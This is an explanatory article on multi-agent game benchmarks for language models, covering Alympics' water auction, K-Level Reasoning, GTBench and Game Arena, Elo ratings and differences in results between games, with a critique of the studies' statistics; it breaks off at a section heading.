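# Multi-agent game benchmarks for language models: Alympics, GTBench and why results differ from game to game

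## How language models are made to play games, and how their play is scored

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to produce text. A multi-agent game benchmark gives the model a description of a game and prompts it for a move, repeating this until the game ends. The other player may be a simple program, a person or another language model. In Alympics (2023), for example, copies of GPT-4 bid against one another for water. Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, is a larger example, where 39 models had played ten games by November 2026.

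Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Game Arena* that models eventually get nearly everything right on a fixed set of questions, and that the questions may leak into training data. In a game, the opponents get stronger as the models do, and nobody has to judge the quality of an answer because the rules determine the winner. So far, though, a model that wins at one game may lose badly at another, and asking a model to reason before it moves sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Understanding either finding requires knowing what happens in a turn of play and what the scores measure.

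### One turn of play

The model does not keep the board. A separate program, the environment, does that, and many benchmarks build theirs on OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games from Google DeepMind. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBENCH*, put a "prompt adapter" between the environment and the model, and a turn then goes like this:

1. The environment takes the current position and works out which moves are legal.
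2. The adapter turns this into text: the rules, the moves so far, the legal moves, and the format for the answer.
3. The model replies, also in text.
4. The adapter searches the reply for a move in the right format.
5. The environment plays the move, and the turn passes to the opponent.

*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) prints a complete example from Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards (Jack, Queen, King), one card per player and bets of one chip. The prompt gives the model's card (the Jack), the betting so far (one check) and the size of the pot (two chips). It offers action 0 (check) and action 1 (bet). The model must write its reasoning before its action, so that it cannot pick a move and invent the reasons afterwards. The example also contains conflicting instructions, presumably by accident. One line calls for a reply of only "0" or "1", and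 a few lines later another calls for a structured reply with both reasoning and action.

Benchmarks handle illegal moves quite differently, which affects what their scores mean. Duan and colleagues keep playing until they have 50 matches in which every move was legal, and the published score leaves out the rest. This excludes few matches for most models. But in Breakthrough, a race between two rows of pawn-like pieces, only 58% of CodeLlama-34b-Instruct's matches were valid when it reasoned before moving, compared with 89% when it answered directly.

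Game Arena is harsher. In chess, the model gets the position and the move history but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, it is told only that the move was invalid, and after three failed retries it loses the game. In poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check, or a fold if there is a bet to call. In Werewolf, a hidden-role game for eight players, a model that keeps sending unreadable replies forfeits its turn. *LLM CHESS* (2025) is somewhere in between. The model can request the board or the list of legal moves before moving, and after an illegal attempt it gets an error message with the rejected move and the position.

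So a chess result from Game Arena depends on both keeping track of the rules and choosing good moves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the best Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten.

### Ways of asking for a move

The same position can go to the model with different instructions about reasoning. Duan and colleagues compare four:

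- *Direct prompting* asks for the move and forbids any explanation.
- *Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting* asks the model to think about its situation in writing, then give its move.
- *Self-consistent CoT* runs the chain-of-thought prompt several times (five in GTBench) and plays the move that comes up most often.
- *Tree-of-thought* has the model write several candidate lines of thought and vote on the most promising one, then propose several moves on that basis and vote again.

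These methods date from a time when models mostly reasoned in writing only when asked to. Reasoning models are trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to reason at length before every answer. They still reason when given a "direct" prompt, but the reasoning is left out of the visible reply.

### Kinds of game

A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in Tic-Tac-Toe. Dividing a pile of peppers, strawberries and cherries is not zero-sum, because players who value the items differently can both gain from a deal.

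GTBench classifies games by whether they have hidden information and, separately, by whether they involve chance. Connect Four has *complete information* because both players see the whole board, while Kuhn poker has *incomplete information* because neither player sees the other's card. (Game theorists usually say "perfect" and "imperfect" here, as Game Arena does, and reserve "complete" for games in which everyone knows the payoffs.) Nim, in which players take matches from piles, is *deterministic* because it involves no chance. Pig, in which a player rolls a die for points and loses the turn's points on a 1, is *probabilistic*, although it has no hidden information.

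Players may move in turn, as in Connect Four, or simultaneously, as in a sealed-bid auction. GTBench calls these games "dynamic" and "static" respectively, but the terms are best avoided because the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is labelled dynamic in the main text and static in the appendix.

The Prisoner's Dilemma also shows the difference between *one-shot* and *repeated* games. Two prisoners each choose to stay silent or to testify. In GTBench's version, each serves one year if both stay silent and two if both testify. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the silent one serves three. A one-shot game ends after this choice, while a repeated game has many rounds, so each player can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. The simplest way to do this is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

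### Four yardsticks

The weakest opponent is a random player, which picks each legal move with equal probability. Losing to it suggests that a model has not understood the game at all or cannot follow the instructions.

Strong game-playing programs are at the other end, and the usual choice is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). From the current position, the program simulates many possible continuations to the end of the game, partly at random, and records who wins each one. It spends more and more of its simulations on the moves that have gone well, then plays the move that looks best. Duan and colleagues gave it 1,000 simulations, which is enough for nearly perfect play on small boards.

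A third option is to let language models play each other. This avoids opponents that are much too weak or too strong, but the scores are relative, so a good score may only mean that the other models played poorly.

Finally, one can compare the play with what game theory prescribes. The central concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both prisoners to testify. Whatever the other does, a prisoner who testifies gets a sentence one year shorter (zero years instead of one, or two instead of three), even though both would serve less time if both stayed silent. *Regret* measures how much better a player would have done with the best alternative, given what the others did. A prisoner who stays silent has a regret of one year, whatever the other does.

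Equilibrium play is hard to grade because it often involves deliberate randomness. In the Kuhn poker prompt above, where the model holds the Jack and its opponent has checked, the equilibrium strategy is to bluff with a bet one time in three. Either "check" or "bet" is therefore acceptable on a single hand, and only the frequencies over many hands can show whether the model plays correctly. Equilibrium play also protects a player from exploitation without taking full advantage of a weak opponent. Against someone who never folds, for example, bluffing with the Jack just loses chips. Many games also have no known solution. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists checkers (a draw) and Four in a Row (a win for the first player) as solved among Game Arena's ten games, but not chess or no-limit poker.

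A model can do well or badly at the same game depending on the opponent used to score it. In GTBench, language models from 2023 and 2024 played Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim. All of them did well against the random player, but all of them scored −1 against MCTS, the lowest score on a scale from −1 to 1. Since a draw earns half a point, a score of −1 means they lost practically every game, even in Tic-Tac-Toe, where competent play always secures at least a draw. Because every model got the lowest score, the MCTS results also can't be used to tell better models from worse ones.

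### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

When many models play each other, researchers usually boil the results down to one number per model. The best-known method is the Elo rating, from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Suppose A is rated 100 points above B. Then 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and E_A = 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

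In the classic version of Elo, a player's rating changes after every match by K × (actual score − expected score). Duan and colleagues start every model at 1500 and set K to 20, so a model rated 100 points above its opponent gains about 7 points for a win and drops about 13 for a loss. A drawback of this method is that the final ratings depend on the order of the matches.

The Bradley–Terry model removes that problem by fitting all the results at once. It gives each player a positive strength γ and sets the probability that A beats B at γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). Defining a player's rating as R = 400 log₁₀ γ gives the Elo formula. A 100-point lead means A's strength is about 1.78 times B's, so A's chance of winning is again 1.78/2.78, or 64%. Game Arena's chess ratings come from such a fit. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary and a 1500 in GTBench can't be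 compared with a 1500 in Game Arena.

These ratings assume that each player has a single strength that carries over from one opponent to the next. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must lead C by 200 and should score about 76% against C. This assumption can fail. If three players beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, they all get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even match for every pair. Milder cases occur in practice. In Game Arena's poker tournament, GPT-5 mini lost far more chips overall than any other model, yet won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

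### Cross-game heterogeneity

The assumption becomes more doubtful when one rating has to cover several games. *Cross-game heterogeneity* means differences in how models compare from one game to another, beyond any overall difference in strength. An invented example, with average scores against the same set of opponents:

| | Board game | Card game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
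| Model B | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 60% |

Model A leads by 30 percentage points in the board game and trails by 10 in the card game, so it is stronger overall by 10 points. If the models differed only in overall strength, A would lead by 10 points in each game, 70% to 60% in the board game and 60% to 50% in the card game. The lower scores in the card game would not matter, because they would affect both models equally. Each model's actual score in each game is 10 points away from what overall strength and the difficulty of the game would predict, and this gap is the model-by-game difference.

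Results are heterogeneous when the gaps between models differ from game to game, even if the ranking stays the same. For example, one model might lead another by 30 points in one game and by 5 in another. Some of this variation comes from the games themselves, because luck and easy draws hide differences in skill. In Plomecka and colleagues' ratings, the best and worst models are 1,648 Elo points apart in chess but only 317 apart in bargaining.

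Chance can also produce a pattern like the one in the table. GTBench plays 50 matches per pairing, and over that many, a model with an even chance of winning each match will win less than 43% or more than 57% of them about a third of the time. Chance affects poker results even more, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 20,000 hands. They dealt every sequence of cards twice and swapped the seats in between.

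Large differences between games remain even with that much play. Plomecka and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall ratings were almost equal in the first release of their leaderboard (247 and 243). Across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus won 54 of their games, drew one and lost 13. Sol won at poker, 118 matches to 82. Opus's advantage didn't extend to every board game, as Sol won all eight of their chess games.

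## Alympics: one auction for water, played by copies of GPT-4

The Alympics study uses one game and one model, so it can't show differences of this kind between games. Mao, Cai and colleagues (2023) designed *ALYMPICS* to provide a substitute for human subjects, not to compare models. Game theorists often can't deduce how people will behave in a complicated game, and experiments with people are expensive, slow and hard to repeat. Copies of GPT-4 can play the same game repeatedly, and if they behave enough like people, researchers can use them to test hypotheses about human strategy.

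The framework has a "sandbox playground" and "agent players". The playground holds the rules, the settings and the records of past games. An agent player is a language model with a memory of earlier rounds and its current status in the game, and researchers can add a persona or an extra reasoning routine. People can also join as players, though none played against GPT-4 in the published experiments.

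Many games would fit this framework, but the paper tests only an auction for water. The code that Mao, Cai and colleagues released also has this auction as its only example, and it lists the paper under a slightly different title, *LLM Agents Meet Game Theory*. The results therefore vary only between conditions and players within a single game.

### The Water Allocation Challenge

Five residents of a town in drought try to stay alive for 20 days.

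| Resident | Daily salary | Daily water need |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | $70 | 8 units |
| Bob | $75 | 9 units |
| Cindy | $100 | 10 units |
| David | $120 | 11 units |
| Eric | $120 | 12 units |

Each day the town announces its water supply, which is always less than the 50 units the five residents need in total. Each resident then submits one sealed bid for their entire need. The highest bidder gets water first, then the next highest bidder whose need the remaining water can cover, and so on. If two bids tie, the resident with the smaller need goes first. Afterwards, everyone sees all the bids and each resident's health and money.

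The prompt doesn't specify what a winner pays, but the game records in the appendix show that winners pay their own bid and losers pay nothing. Bids are ranked by total dollars, not dollars per unit. An offer of $101 for 12 units beats one of $100 for 8, so needing little water helps Alex only when there is a tie or when too little water remains for anyone else.

Residents start with 8 health points and gain 2 for each day with water, up to a maximum of 10. They lose 1 point on the first day without water, 2 on the second in a row, 3 on the third, and so on, and the count resets when they get water. A resident dies at 0 points or below. Someone who never wins the auction drops from 8 points to 7, then 5, then 2, and dies on day 4 at −2. To last all 20 days, a resident has to win at least seven times, with the wins spaced fairly evenly.

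Mao and colleagues set the supply at three levels, and within each level every whole number of units is equally likely. At the lowest level the town has 10 to 20 units a day. The two smallest needs add up to 17, so at 7 of the 11 possible amounts only one resident can drink. If Eric wins, only Alex can also drink, and only on a 20-unit day.

| Supply | Units per day | Average share of total need | Most drinks possible in 20 days, on average |
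|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10–20 | 30% | 27 |
| Medium | 15–25 | 40% | 36 |
| High | 20–30 | 50% | 47 |

The last column follows from the rules if we generously assume that the residents with the smallest needs win whenever this lets more people drink. Keeping all five residents alive takes at least 35 drinks, seven each. So at low supply somebody almost always has to die, however well everyone bids, and medium supply leaves hardly any drinks to spare.

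The prompt template for announcing the daily results, as printed in the appendix, lists the five needs as 15, 10, 20, 8 and 25 units, which contradicts the rules. If the experiments used the template as printed, GPT-4 got conflicting information every day about who could be served.

### Survival and prices

The experiment covered the three supply levels, each with and without personas. Each of the six conditions had ten games, for a total of 60. In every round, each copy of GPT-4 received the rules, its own earlier replies, the earlier bids and everyone's status, then gave a bid with an explanation.

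Fewer residents survived at low supply than at medium or high supply. In the low-supply games without personas, Alex and Bob each survived only 10% of the time. They have the lowest salaries, and the same model also played the residents who did better, so their survival rates are very little evidence of how well GPT-4 plays. Any comparison of players in this auction first has to account for the unequal salaries. Researchers later ran a different kind of experiment, using shortened versions of the game to compare prompting methods, such as the ten-day version in *K-Level Reasoning* (2024). *SOM* (2026) gives all five players the same $100 a day.

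In one low-supply game, the town had 19 units of water on day 7. The copy of GPT-4 playing Eric had 1 health point left and bid $300, explaining that it needed water that day to avoid death. Bob bid $200, David $180, Alex $150 and Cindy $120. Eric received 12 units, and the remaining 7 were too few for anyone else. Bob, the second-highest bidder, died.

Mao and colleagues take explanations like Eric's as evidence that the agents plan ahead and adapt. That is plausible for Eric's bid, which clearly fits the situation. But the prompt asks for the bid before the explanation, so the agents may invent their reasons afterwards.

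The researchers tracked prices by recording the lowest successful bid each day. They also had ten people play the game, five with low supply and five with high supply, and found that the bidding trends and survival rates resembled GPT-4's. In the human low-supply game, the winning bid was $40 on day 1, $81 on day 2, $269 on day 3 and $432 on day 7. The five residents together earn $485 a day, but usually only one of them spends anything, so savings build up and bids rise.

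The person in Alex's seat bid $275 out of $280 on day 4, lost, and died without ever getting water, as in the calculation above. On day 7 the person in Cindy's seat bid their whole balance of $431, and the person in Eric's seat, who had $503, bid $432. Balances are public, so a richer player can work out exactly how much it takes to outbid a poorer one. Only two players were left after that, and the winning bid dropped to $20 on day 8.

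Mao and colleagues also found that games with less water at the start had more at the end relative to the survivors' needs, which they connect with more aggressive bidding under scarcity. But deaths alone could produce the same pattern. In the low-supply human game, only the players in David's and Eric's seats survived, and the average supply of 15 units a day covered 65% of the 23 they needed. In the high-supply human game, only the player in Alex's seat died, and the average supply of 25 units covered 60% of the 42 the other four needed.

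### Personas

In half of the games, each copy of GPT-4 also received a profession, a personality and a life story. Alex was unemployed, irritable and of low intelligence. Bob was a kind schoolteacher, Cindy an empathetic psychologist, David a brilliant but socially anxious mathematician, and Eric a charismatic marketing executive.

With personas, overall survival went up at low supply and down at medium supply. Cindy and David survived less often, and Eric survived more often. So the mathematician, whose persona included an extremely high IQ and a constant search for the optimal solution, did worse than the same model without a persona.

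Mao and colleagues call some of these changes significant, but they report no significance tests and ran only ten games per condition. With so few games, even a jump from one survival in ten to six in ten would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.057). The changes are also hard to interpret because all five players got their personas at once. David may have died more often because of the mathematician persona, or because the marketing executive bid higher.

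Later experiments give some reason to doubt that a personality description reliably changes strategy. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested models on positions from the board game Ludo and found that most persona instructions had weak effects. Telling Claude Haiku to play safely even made it more aggressive. When it had to choose between capturing a piece and moving to safety, it captured 88% of the time, up from 66%. The strongest effects came from a "greedy" persona, which named a concrete goal, advancing towards home. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) found that some personas associated with strategic thinking improved play in a world-domination board game, but only when an intermediate step translated the persona into values for the heuristics that guided the moves.

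In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), personas based on real participants moved the models somewhat closer to human behaviour without changing the main results. But personas had a strong effect in *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), where their wording changed which outcome the models settled on even though the payoffs stayed fixed. With personas, more than 99% of the equilibria the models reached were the "Green Transition" outcome.

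These findings may differ because a persona matters when it suggests a particular action. It is clear how a greedy player should act in Ludo, but much less clear what an empathetic psychologist should bid for ten units of water.

### The ten judges

The ten people who played the auction all had at least a bachelor's degree, in fields including economics, psychology and computer science. After playing, they rated their own performance from 1 to 5 on five criteria. They then rated GPT-4's play in 30 game records, half of them from games with personas. Five of the ten rated each record.

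| Criterion | GPT-4's play, rated by the judges | Judges' play, rated by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Using information | 3.33 | 3.60 |
| Logical reasoning | 3.47 | 3.50 |
| Strategic effectiveness | 3.46 | 3.30 |
| Adaptability | 3.42 | 3.70 |
| Long-term planning | 3.88 | 3.40 |

In the games with personas, the judges also rated how well the play fitted the persona. These ratings averaged 3.51 and varied more than those on any other criterion.

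Mao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 plans further ahead than the human players but is worse at using new information and adjusting its strategy. This fits the judges' comments that the agents tended to save money for later auctions, while the judges themselves had concentrated on winning the current one.

The gaps between GPT-4 and the judges are too small to rule out chance on any of the five criteria, so they don't support the conclusion. Only ten people rated themselves, so their average has a standard error of 0.40 points for long-term planning, where the gap is 0.48, and 0.34 for adaptability, where the gap is 0.28.

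The two columns also measure different things. In the left one, people rate somebody else's play from a written record that includes explanations for every bid, while in the right one they rate their own play from memory, knowing how the game ended for them. Self-ratings are a poor guide to performance in general. *Investigating people's metacognitive insight into their own face abilities* cites a synthesis of research from many fields that found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and performance. Beginners may be especially unreliable, and the judges of the water auction rated themselves after one game. In *The evolution of self and hetero-evaluation of repeated high fidelity simulation scenarios*, anaesthesia trainees went through the same simulated emergency four times and overestimated their improvement in the first two rounds, compared with outside experts' assessments.

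The human players' self-ratings seem to follow the outcome of their game. At high supply, the one player who died rated their own long-term planning 1, and the four survivors rated theirs 4 or 5. The average planning rating was 3.8 at high supply and 3.0 at low supply, where three of the five players died. This 0.8 gap between two groups of people is larger than the gap between people and GPT-4. With a different mix of easy and hard games, the humans could have scored higher than GPT-4 on planning.

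A better comparison would have put humans and GPT-4 in the same seats at the same supply levels, then had outside judges rate the games without knowing which were which.

### Models and people in other auctions

Ratings of quality also don't show whether the models bid as people do, which is the question behind Alympics. Two players who both deserve a 4 for planning can bid completely different amounts. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the question more directly by comparing five models with published experiments on human bidders. More than 1,000 simulated auctions with over 5,000 GPT-4o bidders cost less than $400.

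Theory gives an exact benchmark for the auctions they used. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bid, so it is better to bid less than the item is worth to you. With n bidders whose values come from a uniform distribution starting at zero, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times the bidder's own value, or 80% of it with five bidders. The water auction has no simple formula like this, because the value of a drink depends on the player's health and savings and on the other players.

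People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little. The models' errors also differed in size from people's. But the three larger models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) tended to do worse in the auctions that people found harder. People's bids were off by an average of 24.8% of the expected equilibrium bid in first-price auctions and 5.6% in second-price auctions, and these three models also did worse in first-price auctions. Across five types of auction, the rank correlation between difficulty for GPT-4o and difficulty for people was 0.60.

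If the same holds for the water auction, broad comparisons in Alympics, such as fiercer competition when water is scarce, are more likely to carry over to people than any particular bid or survival rate. Shah and colleagues also found that a model can play too well to show which auctions people find hard. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model they tested, made too few errors to show this, bidding almost exactly at the equilibrium in the private-value auctions for which they had usable bids.

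## The water auction as a test of prompting methods

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning with Large Language Models*, turned the water auction into the Survival Auction Game, which puts all five residents on equal terms. Five of the seven authors, all at Microsoft Research Asia, had also worked on Alympics. To compare prompting methods, they had GPT-4 play all five residents. One player used the method under test, and its four opponents all used the same alternative method.

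Every resident now earns $100 a day and needs 10 units of water a day. The town has exactly 10 units a day, so only one resident can drink. If the highest bids tie, nobody gets water. The game lasts 10 days instead of 20, and the health rules are the same.

The score is the average day a player reaches. A player who never drinks dies on day 4, so scores run from 4 to 10. Lasting all ten days takes at least three drinks, so at most three of the five players can do it.

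### Level-k thinking

Zhang and colleagues also used a guessing game. Five players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins the round. If you expect the others to average 50, you should answer about 40. If you expect them to work this out and answer 40, you should answer 32, and so on. In equilibrium, everyone chooses 1.

*Level-k thinking* describes players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player picks at random or picks 50, a level-1 player answers 40, and a level-2 player answers 32. In general, a level-k player answers 50 × 0.8^k.

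Nagel (1995) introduced this way of reading guesses in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, which reports games played by groups of 15 to 18 people. When the target was half or two-thirds of the average, almost half of the first-round choices were close to level 1 or level 2. Only 6–10% were at level 3 or higher. The best answer is one level above the other players, which may be far from the equilibrium. With a target of half the average, the best answer was about 13.5, close to level 2 (12.5), while the equilibrium was 0.

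### The K-Level algorithm

K-Level Reasoning builds these steps into a program that calls the model several times. Zhang and colleagues number the levels differently, with K=1 for a player who answers without predicting anyone. At K=2, their usual setting, a turn goes like this:

1. For each opponent, the program calls GPT-4 in that opponent's place, with the state of the game and the opponent's past moves, and gets a predicted move.
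2. It gives these predictions to GPT-4 in the player's own place and asks for a reply.

In one example from the guessing game, the predictions are 50, 57, 45 and 55. They average 51.75, and 80% of that is 41.4, so GPT-4 recommends 41 or 42.

At K=3, each prediction is a K=2 calculation in which the simulated opponent first predicts everyone else's bid. With four opponents, K=2 takes five calls per turn. Following the algorithm literally takes 21 calls at K=3 and 85 at K=4, although a program could avoid many of these calls by reusing predictions.

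The most informative comparison is with Prediction Chain of Thought, which I will call *CoT with prediction*.

One method asks GPT-4 to predict each opponent's move and choose its own in a single reply, whereas K-Level makes a separate call for each opponent. Zhang and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4 that it was a game expert (Persona), having it draw lessons after each round (Reflexion), and having a second call criticise its draft move (Self-Refine).

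### Results in three games

The 2025 conference version of *K-Level Reasoning* adds a negotiation over peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each figure below is an average over seven sets of opponents, one set for each method.

| Method | Guessing game, rounds won | Auction, days survived | Negotiation, games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16% | 6.51 | 39% |
| CoT | 42% | 7.44 | 54% |
| CoT with prediction | 40% | 6.17 | 54% |
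| Persona | 41% | 7.59 | 38% |
| Reflexion | 24% | 4.82 | 52% |
| Self-Refine | 37% | 7.73 | 54% |
| K-Level (K=2) | 65% | 9.01 | 59% |

The conference version's main results list CoT's average in the guessing game as 32%. This is a misprint, because the seven results in that column average 42%, as the paper's cost comparison also reports. At 32%, predicting the opponents would seem to improve on ordinary CoT.

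CoT beat direct prompting in all three games, a better result for CoT than GTBench later reported. Adding a prediction helped only compared with direct prompting, and only in the guessing game and the negotiation. In the auction, CoT with prediction did worse than plain CoT against all seven sets of opponents.

An example in the appendix suggests one reason. GPT-4 predicts bids of $30, $40, $50 and $60, then bids $35 because this is more than the lowest of them. But only the highest bidder gets water, so the bid would lose even if every prediction were right. The K-Level example contains the same mistake, with a bid of $35 against a predicted high of $40. A player in the guessing game can turn predictions into a good move with just an average and a multiplication, while a bidder in the auction has to work out what bid would win and whether today's water is worth paying that much for.

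Zhang and colleagues attribute K-Level's advantage to better predictions. From the first round of the guessing game, its predictions were closer than those of CoT with prediction. In the auction, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant against only three of the seven sets of opponents. K-Level also used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as CoT in the guessing game and three times as many in the auction. The extra tokens can't fully explain K-Level's advantage, since Self-Refine used even more and did worse.

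*Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support for the approach. Its method also has a model reason in repeated steps about how others will play, and it produced stronger and less exploitable strategies in auctions and resource allocation.

The negotiation result needs a different caveat. The game isn't zero-sum, but the player with more points is scored as the winner. In the example in *K-Level Reasoning*, there are three kinds of item and five of each. One player values them at 7, 2 and 1 points apiece, and the other at 5, 0 and 8. They agree on a split worth 36 points to the first player and 45 to the second, so the second wins. Giving the first player all of the first two kinds and the second player all of the third would have raised the total from 81 points to 85, but the second player would have lost 45 to 40.

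The Prisoner's Dilemma shows more clearly that deeper reasoning need not lead to better outcomes. When both copies of GPT-4 played at K=1, they cooperated in all ten games. When both played at K=3, they betrayed each other in all ten, which is the equilibrium but leaves both worse off than cooperating.

### How much depends on the opponents

The averages hide large differences between opponents. These are the auction results for four of the methods, in days survived:

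| Player's method | Against direct | Against CoT | Against CoT with prediction | Against K-Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.9 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| CoT | 7.0 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| CoT with prediction | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| K-Level | 9.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 6.8 |

A directly prompted player reached day 8.5 on average against opponents who used CoT with prediction, but against K-Level opponents it barely outlived a player who never drinks. The choice of opponents can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In the guessing game, CoT with prediction won 45% of rounds against CoT opponents, compared with 32% for CoT. Against Persona opponents, it won only 11%, compared with 37% for CoT.

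K-Level had another advantage in these matches because it used GPT-4 to predict opponents that were also copies of GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran the guessing game against simple programs. When all four programs chose the previous round's target number, K-Level won 75% of rounds, while the other methods won between 1% and 27%. When random noise was added to the programs' choices, K-Level won 18%, about the same as several other methods.

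They also compared K=2 with K=3 and concluded that being exactly one level ahead is best. Moving to K=3 lowered the win rate against direct prompting from 82% to 77% and raised it against K=2 opponents from 52% to 60%. Each figure comes from only 100 rounds, so chance could easily explain both changes. Being more than one level ahead is also harmless in some cases. If four opponents all choose 50, any whole number from 21 to 49 wins, including the level-1, level-2 and level-3 answers. Overshooting becomes harmful when the opponents' choices are more spread out.

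In practice, players also have to work out what level their opponents are reasoning at. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* tests this separately in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests models under two conditions. In one, the prompt describes how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model sees only a sample of the opponent's past moves and has to infer that depth.

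### Ten games per pairing

The results for each pairing in the guessing game and the auction come from ten games. Auction scores must fall between 4 and 10 days, so the standard error of each figure in the table above could be as high as one day. The negotiation results are more reliable because they come from 100 games per pairing, with swapped seats and three repetitions.

The p-values that Zhang and colleagues report for the auction match a paired t-test on seven pairs of averages, one for each set of opponents. K-Level's lead is significant against CoT (p = 0.010) but not against Persona (p = 0.074). Applied to the other methods, the same test suggests that CoT's lead over direct prompting is also real (p = 0.013), while the gap between direct prompting and CoT with prediction could easily be chance (p = 0.51). These tests measure how consistent a lead is across seven ways of prompting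 GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about other models.

### Strategic depth compared with people

The guessing game allows a comparison with people, because the level-k formula also converts an average first-round choice into a depth of reasoning. An average of 40 corresponds to a depth of 1, and 32 to a depth of 2. In the human games the target was two-thirds of the average, so a depth of 1 corresponds to 33.3.

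| Players | Target | Average choice | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 0.8 | 47.3 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4, CoT with prediction | 0.8 | 44.0 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, K-Level (K=2) | 0.8 | 38.4 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4, CoT | 0.8 | 37.8 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4, K-Level (K=3) | 0.8 | 32.8 | 1.89 |
| Students in a laboratory | 2/3 | 35.1 | 0.87 |
| Students in class | 2/3 | 26.8 | 1.53 |
| Students at home | 2/3 | 25.2 | 1.68 |
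| Newspaper readers | 2/3 | 23.1 | 1.91 |
| Internet newsgroup | 2/3 | 22.2 | 2.01 |
| Game theorists | 2/3 | 17.2 | 2.63 |

*K-Level Reasoning* emphasises that GPT-4's reasoning depth rises from 0.25 to 1.89, almost the same as the newspaper readers'. But most of that depth comes from the program. Direct prompting gives 47.3, and each further step should multiply that figure by 0.8. One more step should therefore give about 37.8 and two more about 30.3, which is not far from the actual results for K=2 and K=3.

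First-round depth also doesn't explain which method wins. CoT scored slightly higher on it than K-Level at K=2, yet K-Level won far more rounds. K-Level's advantage probably comes from later rounds, when it can use past moves.

The human averages are also hard to interpret because they mix very different players. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) describes contests in three publications with about 7,900 entries. The most popular answers were around 33, around 22, and the equilibrium of 0 or 1, so an average of 23 doesn't mean that the typical reader took two steps. The winning numbers were between 13 and 17. Of 50 readers whose comments described the equilibrium, 29 deliberately chose a higher number, correctly expecting that others wouldn't reason all the way to the equilibrium.

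A person's depth of reasoning in one game may not predict their depth in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber had the same people play guessing games and "undercutting" games, and found no correlation between their estimated levels in the two types of game, according to lecture slides from Columbia University.

### Smaller and open models

K-Level prompting partly made up for a weaker model. Against opponents not using K-Level, GPT-3.5 with K-Level won 29% of rounds in the guessing game and survived 7.8 days in the auction. GPT-4 with direct prompting won 18% and survived 6.9 days, but GPT-4 with ordinary CoT won 47% and also survived 7.8 days.

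The stronger models gained more from K-Level against the simple programs. The open model Llama-2-7B improved from 13% of rounds to 18%, GPT-3.5 from 18% to 35%, and GPT-4 from 26% to 65%. This makes sense if the method relies on the model both to predict the opponents and find a good reply.

The opposite happened in SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social situations in which GPT-4 grades the conversations. K-Level raised the score of the open model Llama-3.1-70B from 2.98 to 3.52, but GPT-4o's score rose only from 3.51 to 3.59, which was not a significant change. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the GPT-4 grader is biased towards its own family of models, which would leave GPT-4o less room to improve.

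Model size also affects play without special prompting. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), among models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones tended to play at higher levels when guessing two-thirds of the average. A 32-billion-parameter model broke the pattern by settling on a constant answer. None of the models showed signs of changing level from round to round. Nagel found something similar in people. Their guesses fell over four rounds because they started each round from the previous average, but their most common depth of reasoning stayed the same.

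## GTBench: ten games and what they showed

Alympics uses one game and *K-Level Reasoning* a few, and both rely mainly on GPT-4. In GTBench, Duan and colleagues tested several models on ten games, so their results can show whether a model that does well at one game also does well at another. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later tournaments cover current ones.

### The games and their labels

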